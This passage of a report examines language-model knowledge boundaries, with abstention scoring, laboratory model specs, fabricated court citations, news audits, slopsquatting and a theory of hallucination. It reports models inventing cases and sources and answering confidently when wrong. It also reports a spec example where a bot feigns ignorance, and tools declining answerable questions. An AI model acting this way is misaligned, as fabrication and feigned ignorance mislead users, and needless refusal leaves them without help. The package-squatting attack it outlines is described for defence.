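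The abstentions may also reflect real uncertainty. Assuming its other answers stayed the same, the model had been getting about 58% of the abandoned problems right, not much better than a coin flip, compared with 88% of the problems it still attempted. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the option to abstain made no difference to accuracy. So the model abstained mostly where it had been close to guessing, but whether it abstained at all depended on whether that option was listed.

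## The argument that trustworthy deployment needs a known boundary

A model that replies "I don't know" helps its user only if a wrong answer would have done some harm, and it helps more if the user can then get the answer elsewhere. So the case for marking a model's knowledge boundary depends on people and their work as much as on models. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Language models will go on making some errors.
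2. Users cannot pick out the errors from the text of the answers alone.
3. In many uses, a wrong answer costs more than no answer.
4. A user or a system that learns an answer is doubtful can do something better than act on it, such as look it up or ask an expert.
5. Models can supply a signal of doubt that is good enough to use.

The conclusion is that anyone who deploys a model for those uses should find out where its knowledge boundary lies and make it visible, because otherwise the system does not deserve trust.

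These premises are all empirical except the third, which is partly a value judgment. A hospital can count the patients harmed by wrong doses and by late ones, but it has to decide how many late doses are as bad as one wrong dose.

Premises 1 and 5 are both true only if the signal of doubt is useful but imperfect. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will stay unanswerable however good models become. This doesn't make premise 1 true by logic alone, because a model can decline those questions. Errors will continue only if models also fail to decline some questions they should, and a perfect signal of doubt would end those errors.

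An example from the same paper illustrates premise 2. In November 2025 the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, but a reader who didn't know the term couldn't have told that from any one reply. Seeing all three would have given the reader good reason to doubt them.

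If true, the premises establish only that a signal of doubt makes some deployments better. To show that trustworthy deployment *needs* one, a proponent would also have to rule out other ways of getting the same benefit.

### Who holds it, and in what form

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li and colleagues, bases its argument on failures that it attributes to models being unaware of their knowledge boundaries. A model may hold a fact and still repeat a falsehood from its prompt. It may invent details in medicine or law, where its training text was thin, or pick one reading of an ambiguous question at random. Unawareness explains some of these failures better than others. If a model lacked a point of law, being aware of the gap would change only whether it answered, and it would still lack the knowledge. Li and colleagues also concede that existing studies have not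 analysed these failures in terms of the knowledge boundary, so their explanation still needs testing.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) make a moral version of the argument in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They start from society's expectation that scientists and teachers will communicate uncertainty and the limits of their own expertise. Language models write with the same assurance about everything, which creates a false sense of trustworthiness. Wachter and colleagues worry less about obvious hallucinations than about "careless speech", their term for small inaccuracies and oversimplifications in a confident tone, which can convince even experts.

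However, they also hold that models have no internal conception of expertise or confidence, which contradicts premise 5. They therefore propose that companies providing models should have a legal duty to reduce careless speech. Their claim about models is too strong, given the signal that Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues found in models' internal states. A legal duty could still be a good idea if the signal exists and companies have little reason to show it.

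Kalai and colleagues make the argument from incentives. How bad an error is depends on the situation; for example, a made-up load limit for an elevator is worse than a made-up meaning for an acronym. A model that gets credit for correct answers and no penalty for wrong ones should always guess, so they propose scoring rules under which an unsure model can do better by expressing doubt.

### When an answer is worth giving

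Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, abstaining is worth 0 and an error costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is zero when there is no penalty, so the model should always guess. It rises to 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3, 90% for L = 9 and 99% for L = 99. C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an unclear input.

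The same threshold applies if wrong answers lose no points and abstaining earns t = L/(1 + L) points. Kalai and colleagues prefer this form because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be correct.

Giving abstention a score of zero hides an assumption about what the user does next. If abstaining leaves the user with an outcome worth A points, the threshold becomes

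p > (A + L) / (1 + L)

When L = 9 and a user can look up the right answer with effort worth 0.8 points, A is 0.2 and the threshold rises to 92%. For someone who has nobody else to ask and would be harmed by not getting an answer, A might be −2, and the threshold falls to 70%. A cautious model therefore suits people with few alternatives less well, at least if it applies one threshold to everyone.

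Users seldom tell a model how bad an error would be, but it helps when they do. Kalai and colleagues tested four models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With a penalty of L = 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. The average for xAI's Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models did not adjust enough to stated penalties of 3 and 9. All four scored below zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

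Reporting the probability that an answer is correct removes the need to guess how bad an error would be for the user. An 80% chance of being correct is good enough for a student practising for a quiz but far too low for an engineer checking a load limit. Users who see the probability can apply their own thresholds, whereas a model that only answers or abstains applies a threshold chosen for them.

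### What a signal of doubt is worth

An invented example illustrates premises 3 to 5. A model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, earning 1 point for each correct answer and losing 9 for each wrong one. If it answers everything, it scores 800 − 200 × 9 = −1,000, which is much worse than answering none.

Suppose a signal flags 250 answers, 160 of them wrong. Withholding those answers leaves 710 correct and 40 wrong, for a score of 710 − 360 = 350. The signal is far from perfect, since it also flags 90 correct answers and misses 40 wrong ones.

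Flagged answers can also be checked instead of withheld. Suppose that checking an answer deducts 0.8 points and always produces the right one, so each checked question is worth 0.2 points. Checking all 1,000 answers scores 200. Checking only the 250 flagged answers adds 50 points to the 350, for a total of 400. The table gives the same calculation for other penalties.

| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 9 |
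|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 800 | 600 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Withhold 250 answers at random | 600 | 450 | 0 | −750 |
| Withhold the 250 flagged answers | 710 | 670 | 550 | 350 |
| Check the 250 flagged answers | 760 | 720 | 600 | 400 |
| Check everything | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Random withholding and flagged withholding have the same coverage, so the 1,100-point difference between them at L = 9 comes entirely from how well the flags separate wrong answers from right ones.

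The example also shows what "good enough to use" means in premise 5. If the signal flags 250 answers and w of them are wrong, withholding them at L = 9 scores 10w − 1,250. The signal therefore has to catch more than 125 of the 200 errors for the system to do better than answering nothing. If a person checks the flagged answers instead, the signal has to catch more than 140 errors to beat checking every answer. Flagging 250 answers at random would catch about 50 errors, so a signal can be much better than chance and still fail. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained failed in this way on its second set of questions.

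Even a crude signal of uncertainty can raise a model's average score when wrong answers are penalized. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer a question twice and check whether its two answers agreed. They withheld the answer when the model judged that the two disagreed. With a stated penalty of 1, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. Grok 4's rose by 0.04 and Claude Opus 4.5's by 0.03.

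### Low stakes and high accuracy

When L = 0, the best policy in the table is to answer everything. The flagged answers are correct 36% of the time (90 of 250), so withholding them helps only if the threshold is above 36%, which means an error must lose more than 0.56 points. Errors may never be that harmful for someone who wants party ideas or a first draft of a letter. Premise 3, that a wrong answer is worse than no answer, is therefore too weak. It is true for any L above zero, but a signal of doubt is useful only when some answers fall below the threshold and the user would otherwise have acted on them.

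Some users already take the stakes into account. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One said they trusted the information completely if it was fine to be wrong, and 70–80% if it had to be correct. The stakes don't change how likely an answer is to be correct, but they do change how likely it needs to be before someone acts on it. The percentages are therefore mistaken if taken literally, but they make sense if they describe how ready this person is to act on an answer.

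High accuracy can also make the signal less valuable. If each error loses 9 points (L = 9), a model that gets 995 of 1,000 questions right scores 950, and a perfect signal would add only 45 points. If people used the model only for tasks with that penalty, its average accuracy would be almost all they needed to know. At L = 999, the same model scores −4,000. Better models weaken the argument for ordinary work, but not for work in which a single error can be disastrous.

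Average accuracy also depends on which questions are in the test set. In the example with 800 correct answers, a user whose questions all resemble the flagged ones gets a wrong answer 64% of the time from a model advertised as 80% accurate. Before relying on the average, a hospital or law office would have to show that its own questions resemble the test set, which requires some knowledge of where the model fails.

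### Checking from outside

The strongest reason to doubt that deployment needs a signal from the model is that something else may check the answers. In the example, 5.3% of the answers that the signal doesn't flag are wrong (40 of 750), and correcting an error gains 10 points, so checking one of these answers gains 0.53 points on average. If each check deducts less than 0.53 points, the best policy is to check every answer and ignore the signal. If it deducts between 0.53 and 1 point, the best policy is to check only the flagged answers. Above 1 point, a check deducts more than a correct answer is worth, so the system should withhold the flagged answers.

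Checking an answer is easiest for people like a programmer who can run a full set of tests in seconds, provided that the tests cover what matters. It is probably hardest for people like a patient who would need an appointment with a specialist. The signal is therefore most useful to people who are least able to verify an answer themselves.

The signal can also come from outside the model. A company can test a model on its own documents, find that it does well on product manuals and badly on tax rules, and restrict it to the manuals. The company then knows something about the boundary even if the model has no boundary awareness. A separate program, such as the selector built by Terven and colleagues, can supply the signal too. Premise 5 can therefore be weaker than it looks, because the argument requires only a usable signal, whether from the model or from another source.

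With these corrections, trustworthy deployment needs a known boundary only where errors have serious consequences and checking every answer is impractical. There, the people running the system have to know which answers to doubt, but how they find out is open.

### What the laboratories ask of their models

The main AI companies accept much of the argument, judging by the documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, is a target. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. It also lists communicating uncertainty well among the skills that trust will increasingly depend on.

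The version of October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), asks models to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". This is close to premise 4, since doubt that changes nothing is not worth mentioning. The greater the uncertainty and the worse the consequences of an error, the more explicit the model should be. The document then ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

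confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, call the company's ranking vague. The ranking is consistent with any penalty above zero, so a model could follow it with a threshold of 1% or 99%.

The ranking does add something to the answering rule, because it treats hedged answers separately. Suppose a hedged right answer is worth h points and a hedged wrong one costs g, where h is less than 1 and g is less than L. Hedging then beats abstaining when p > g/(g + h), and a plain answer beats a hedged one when

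p > (L − g) / (L − g + 1 − h)

With L = 9 and invented values of h = 0.8 and g = 3, the model should abstain when its answer has less than a 79% chance of being right, hedge between 79% and 97%, and answer plainly above that. If hedging barely reduces the damage, with g = 8.5 for example, it is never the best choice. In general, a hedge must reduce the harm of a wrong answer by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of a right one (g/L < h). That depends on whether readers notice the hedge and act differently because of it.

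Under the 2025 document, models should also use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. This sounds natural in conversation, but a user who needs 90% certainty can't tell whether "I think" means 60% or 95%. The instruction to express uncertainty is also only a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, so the context of a conversation can override it implicitly. But under a stronger rule in the section on lying, the model should be forthright about its knowledge and confidence unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

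OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that an update of August 18, 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle questions with false premises. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, under the revised text, models should be transparent about what they know and what they don't. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that the form of a reply should suit the individual user. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

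Anthropic has a comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. Under the January 2026 version, honesty includes calibrated uncertainty, meaning Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference may matter less for uncertainty than it sounds, because the model can't determine from either a ranking of outcomes or a virtue of honesty how much an error would harm the person asking.

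### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The argument so far has been about scores, but its conclusion is about trust, which is different from reliance. Reliance means acting on a model's answer. Trust is an attitude towards the model, and a model is trustworthy if it deserves that attitude, whether or not anyone has it. A nurse may trust a dosing tool and still check every figure because the ward's rules require it. A student with ten minutes left may copy an answer from a chatbot they don't trust at all.

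In a 2004 paper on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See argued that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Ryser and colleagues apply Lee and See's scheme to language models. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads people to accept hallucinations, while undertrust leads them to miss help they could safely have used.

Reliance is easily confused with trust. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne as finding that 66% of employees *rely* on model outputs without verifying them, and later as finding that 66% *trust* them without checking. A person who doesn't check may trust the model or may be short of time, and the remedies are different. Knowing that a model often fails might change the mind of someone who trusts it too much, but it won't give a busy employee more time to check.

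Under this argument, calibrated trust in the model as a whole is also not enough. Someone who correctly believes that a model is right 70% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust in it but, like a user of Model A in the earlier example, cannot tell which answers to doubt.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley gives a reason to think that knowing one's limits is part of being trustworthy. In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), she argues that being trustworthy means avoiding commitments that one will not fulfil. A builder can fail at this by agreeing to build a roof and not bothering to finish it, or by sincerely promising a roof that is beyond their skill. The second builder could avoid the failure by becoming more skilled or by declining the job. On this account, a person of modest ability can be fully trustworthy if they know what they can do and promise no more.

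Applied to language models, this supports the argument in a different way, because it doesn't depend on average accuracy. A model that answered half of all questions, got those right and declined the rest would count as more trustworthy than one that answered everything and got 80% right. But it is doubtful whether a program can make a commitment. It is easier to attribute one to the company that offers the model for a purpose, such as answering questions about medicines. Wachter and colleagues similarly note that models cannot be held accountable for what they produce, whereas providers, deployers and users can. If the commitment is the company's, the company has to know the boundary well enough to avoid offering the model for jobs beyond it.

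### Knowing the limits and hiding them

Knowing its limits does not make a party trustworthy if it hides them. A company might measure exactly where its model fails and leave that out of the sales material. On Hawley's account this is no better than ignorance, and arguably worse, because the company takes on commitments it knows the model will not meet. The five premises do not cover this case. Premise 5 has to mean that users receive an honest signal, not only that the model can produce one.

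A model can also hide what it knows by claiming ignorance. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4, wants to keep that private, and instructs the bot to say it doesn't know if anyone asks. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI reasons that the model should follow the developer's instruction, although it warns that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies. The Spec includes a similar example about dangerous chemistry. If a user describes a procedure and tries to get the model to confirm that the procedure makes a weapon, the approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any such application.

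There are good reasons for the chemistry example, since an open refusal would confirm the user's guess, and OpenAI expects such prompts to be extremely rare. But both replies are policy refusals worded as abstentions. Ravikumar's advice to leave policy refusals out of tests of knowledge works only if a tester can recognise them, which the wording of these replies prevents. A developer who wants "I don't know" to mark the knowledge boundary should therefore have the bot openly decline to discuss what it is built on.

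## What goes wrong when the boundary is unmarked

A model's signal of doubt is useful only if its errors cause harm and people would act on the signal. Documented failures provide some evidence of both. Courts keep the best records of these failures because a judge who finds an invented precedent in a filing usually writes down how it got there.

### Court cases that never happened

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers had to oppose a motion to dismiss their client's injury claim against an airline. Their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court rulings, records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist, complete with quotations. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT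 had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in 2025. It held 712 rulings by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026. The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. The latest counts may still rise, since Charlotin adds rulings as they come to light. He credits the decline mostly to better models and tools, and doesn't think the total is large.

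These figures can't be read as error rates, because the database leaves out false citations that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text that went unchallenged. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted the US entries in October 2026 and found 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 158 of the entries involving lawyers carried a penalty or fee award of more than a dollar. The median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

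Some of the harm falls on people who never used the model. In October 2026 a US appeals court removed a federal judge from a case about Mississippi's limits on teaching diversity in public schools. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law clerk had used an AI tool on a temporary order that cited a nonexistent decision, included made-up parts of the legislation and relied on statements from fictitious people. The appeals court also vacated an injunction in the case, so the side that had won it has to argue for it again.

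A warning beside each of the six cases in *Mata* might have helped, because the lawyers would have known exactly what to look up. ChatGPT's notice that it may produce inaccurate information is only a blanket warning, and Wachter and colleagues describe such notices as easily missed.

A model's signal of doubt would probably not have stopped two lawyers who ignored much more specific warnings. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotes in a draft that Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotes that were false or misrepresented, and imposed a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that counsel in *LeTennier* submitted 23 fake citations, many of them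 after learning of the problem.

These examples make warnings look less useful than they are, because the database contains only failures. A lawyer who sees a warning, looks up the case and deletes the citation before filing does not appear in it.

A signal that showed only whether a cited case exists would leave many errors unmarked. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. Someone who finds the case by name may stop checking and miss the last two kinds. Specialised legal tools that retrieve documents before answering reduce the problem but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

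The signal also has to reach people who didn't set out to use a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer generated during a web search.

### Facts that used to be true

In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. One answer named Pope Francis as the sitting pope months after his death, according to Particle News' *Global study finds AI assistants misstate news in nearly half of responses*. Copilot gave wrong results for Portugal's parliamentary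 elections because it overlooked the May 2025 vote.

The study measured errors, not the harm they caused, and it found some improvement. ASIS International reports that 37% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study.

An outdated answer, unlike an invented one, may be well supported by the model's training data. For 12 years, nearly every text that named the current pope named Francis. A model trained on those texts will give "Francis" a high probability and repeat it each time someone asks. Its knowledge boundary moved when Francis died, although its parameters did not change. Checking its token probabilities or the consistency of its answers would therefore probably not reveal the error.

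A date would be a better signal, because office-holders, prices and laws change, and a developer knows roughly when a model's training text ends. If a user asks who the pope is, "Francis, as of early 2025" is as easy to read as "Francis" and shows the user what to check, which most people could do in seconds.

Outdated law is harder to spot than invented case law, and it seldom appears in the court records. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) counted more than 30 instances of outdated advice and more than 15 of repealed laws in Charlotin's database, against about 1,500 of invented case law. Outdated law may be rarer, but it may also escape notice more often, because a search will still find a repealed statute.

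### Invented rules and invented software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a grieving customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which described a bereavement fare policy that did not exist. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay damages and, as laoujin (2026) points out in *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people*, rejected the idea that a company can blame its chatbot. The conversation took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have been a large language model. The case is better evidence that companies can be held liable for a chatbot's wrong answers than of how often language models give them.

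A signal would probably have worked here. The customer had a good reason to get the rule right and could have asked the airline's staff. The airline had the correct rule, so its chatbot could have displayed the policy's text and referred any question the text didn't settle to a person.

Programmers can face a similar error with an attacker involved. Most software uses packages, which are bundles of other people's code that a programmer downloads by name from a public registry. Anyone can register a name that is free. Security researchers call the attack slopsquatting, and it has three steps:

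1. A model writes code that calls for a package that doesn't exist.
2. An attacker who has seen the model produce that name registers it and uploads malicious code.
3. The next programmer who follows the model's instructions installs the attacker's code.

Before the second step, the mistake does little damage because the installation fails and the registry's error message reveals the boundary that the model left unmarked. After the second step, the installation succeeds, and checking that the package exists only makes the programmer more confident.

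Attackers gain most from package names that a model invents repeatedly, because more people will install them. Repeated sampling is also most misleading for these names, because agreement between answers looks like knowledge. It would be better to check when the package appeared and who maintains it. A programmer in a hurry might ignore a warning, and an AI agent that installs packages by itself may have nobody to warn. In both cases it is safer for the system to block unfamiliar packages until someone approves them.

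### Medical advice with facts missing

Medical errors are harder to document than legal ones because the conversations are private and no judge publishes a ruling. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* cites work finding that ChatGPT often gives incorrect or imprecise biomedical advice. Even a model with good medical knowledge can give bad advice if the question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on.

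Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child but leaves out the child's weight. A model may know the whole dosing table and still be unable to choose the right row. If it assumes an average weight, it may recommend too much for a small child. The model would be justified in its high confidence in the table, so a confidence signal that covered only medical knowledge would not indicate the danger.

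The standard advice to consult a doctor is another blanket warning. The model should ask for the child's weight instead. A question is harder to overlook than a warning, since the parent doesn't get a dose until they answer it. If the user can't supply the missing fact, such as the result of a blood test, the model should say which fact it lacks and who could find it out.

### When chatbots stopped declining

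Audits of news questions show what happens when models decline less often. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests ten or eleven chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading online. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* describes three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. With ten chatbots, this gives 300 replies.

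| Round | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the first and last rows and describes a trade-off in which chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer, but then treated unreliable websites as credible. The comparison omits the rise in corrections, from 51% to 65%. Non-answers fell by 31 percentage points, while false claims rose by 17 and corrections by 14.

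Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. If a correction earns 1 point, a non-answer earns 0 and a repeated falsehood loses L points, the average score was 0.51 − 0.18L in August 2024 and 0.65 − 0.35L a year later. The earlier chatbots did better if L is above about 0.82. For wartime propaganda, most people would probably set L higher than that.

The other rounds weaken the evidence for the trade-off. Sadeghi's *Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that in December 2024 chatbots declined to answer fairly often and still repeated 40% of the claims. In July 2025 they declined much less often and repeated half as many. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July's results differed because there was less breaking news. Each round tests only ten claims, so the choice of claims can change the result a lot. The rate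 was still above 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

Chatbots also differ widely in how often they repeat false information. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports August 2025 rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot. By then, none of them declined to answer, so a chatbot can answer nearly everything and still repeat few falsehoods. The earlier non-answers included both abstentions, which cited a training cutoff, and policy refusals, which avoided a sensitive topic.

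In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a test that comes closer to measuring boundary awareness. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, never declined to answer and expressed doubt only 15 times, so at least 119 of its wrong answers carried no warning.

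The researchers had chosen excerpts that a Google search would trace to the source within the first three results. A conventional search engine also marks its limits by returning a "no results" message when it finds nothing. Users of the AI tools could have checked a citation by opening the link, but *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. For Grok 3, 154 of the 200 citations led to error pages, which at least alerted anyone who clicked.

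Chatbots did better in a more recent test. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. This does not show steady improvement, since the share was the same in the July 2025 round, which used different claims. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found in August that several models still repeated false claims after it had published articles about those claims.

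In the NPR test, Meta AI was also asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Few readers would have seen this caveat in time, and someone who stopped after the first few lines would have come away believing the story.

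### A known fact given up for a false claim

Models can also give a wrong answer to a question that is well inside their knowledge boundary. Suppose a model gives the correct answer *a* to a question *q* with probability 0.81. A user then puts a false claim *c* in front of the question, and the model now works from

P(a | c, q)

where it previously worked from P(a | q). If the new value is 0.30, the model will usually answer wrongly, even though the fact is still in its parameters. Under the definitions at the start of the report, this is prompt-sensitive known knowledge.

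*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* cites experiments in which models first answered correctly, then accepted a falsehood when someone argued for it persuasively. A false statement in a retrieved document can have the same effect. Irrelevant details also lower accuracy, especially when they are close in meaning to the subject of the question.

News audits are poor evidence that models abandon facts they have stored. Most of the claims NewsGuard tests are new, so the models have no stored fact to abandon. In August 2025, six of ten chatbots repeated a fabricated insult attributed to a Moldovan politician, but they were relying on a false source for something they had no stored information about. To show that a model abandoned a fact, a tester has to first ask the question without the false claim.

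Training models to ignore the prompt would fix one failure and worsen another. A model that always relied on its parameters would keep naming Francis as the current pope even when the prompt contained a report of his successor's election. A model has to determine in each case whether its memory or the prompt is more reliable.

A boundary signal based only on the question would correctly indicate that the answer was within the model's knowledge, so it would miss the error. A developer could run the question with and without the added claim and check further if the answers differ. This would catch the change but not show which answer was right.

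A user who already believes a false claim may need more than a hint of doubt, and a direct correction is harder to miss. When NPR's testers asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

### What declining costs

The EBU and BBC's guide to errors in news answers lists refusing legitimate news questions as a fault, alongside an over-confident tone. In the Tow Center's test, Copilot avoided many of the false answers that other tools gave, but it declined more questions than it answered. None of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler, so it should have been able to reach every article, and it probably could have answered many of the questions it declined.

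Google's Gemini declined excerpts that seemed political and suggested that the user try Google Search. That was good advice for tracing a quotation, since the researchers had picked excerpts that Google could find. But for questions about foreign propaganda, the same advice could send people to a worse source than the chatbot. NPR found that search engines left false narratives unchallenged more often than chatbots did, and that the AI summaries above the search results did so more often still. The comparison is rough because NPR judged chatbots by their replies, but counted a search as failed when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Google also objects that such queries are rare.

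Refusing to answer harms users most when they have no other source. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by the blogger Willison, points out that most people in the US cannot afford a lawyer and that many litigants therefore depend on free or cheap AI tools. A chatbot that refused every legal question would spare them the invented cases but also deny them help with deadlines, forms and plain explanations of the law. A chatbot would serve them better if it gave this help and declined only to name precedents it could not trace to a real ruling.

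## Why models answer when they do not know

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to ask why a model guesses even when it may decline to answer. Their revised version, published in *Nature* in April 2026, gives two reasons. Learning to imitate text produces some false statements even if the text contains none, and the tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing.

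### From judging statements to writing them

The proof of the first claim uses a model that generates text to classify texts as valid or false. V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of plausible but false ones, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. Training text follows a distribution p that never produces an error. The model's distribution is p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in E.

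Now use the model to judge validity. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random with equal chances. The model counts as accepting a text x if p̂(x) > 1/|E|, and as rejecting it otherwise. If err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of items it judges wrongly, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the weak measure of miscalibration described earlier, the gap between how often the model writes texts above the cut-off and how often such texts occur in the training data.

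If the judge accepts a false text, the model writes that text with a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so each such mistake adds more than twice its share of the test to the model's error rate.

Suppose instead that the judge rejects some valid texts, which make up a share s of the training text and so s/2 of the test. A calibrated model must produce low-probability texts about as often as they occur in training, so they make up a share s of its output, to within δ. Valid texts among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the remaining low-probability texts must be errors.

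The bound can be close to the real error rate, as an invented example shows. The birthdays of 100 people come up equally often, which gives 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. A model has learned 80 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 20 people. It rejects the true statements about those 20, which make up 10% of the test, and classifies everything else correctly. The bound is 2 × 0.10 − 100/36,400 − 0, or 19.7%. The model's real error rate is 19.9%, because it guesses the birthdays of 20 of the 100 people, and those guesses are almost always wrong.

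The same model could avoid every error by never mentioning those 20 people. But then all of its output would come from the other 80 statements, which make up only 80% of the training text, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss when all the high-probability texts are scaled up or down together. As long as δ is not zero, rescaling can lower the loss, so pretraining pushes the model away from this solution.

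### Facts that appear only once

How many facts will a pretrained model be unable to judge? Kalai and colleagues answer this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where no pattern links one answer to another. They count singletons, which are questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data. If N is the number of training examples and sr is the share of them that are singletons, then with at least 99% probability

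err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

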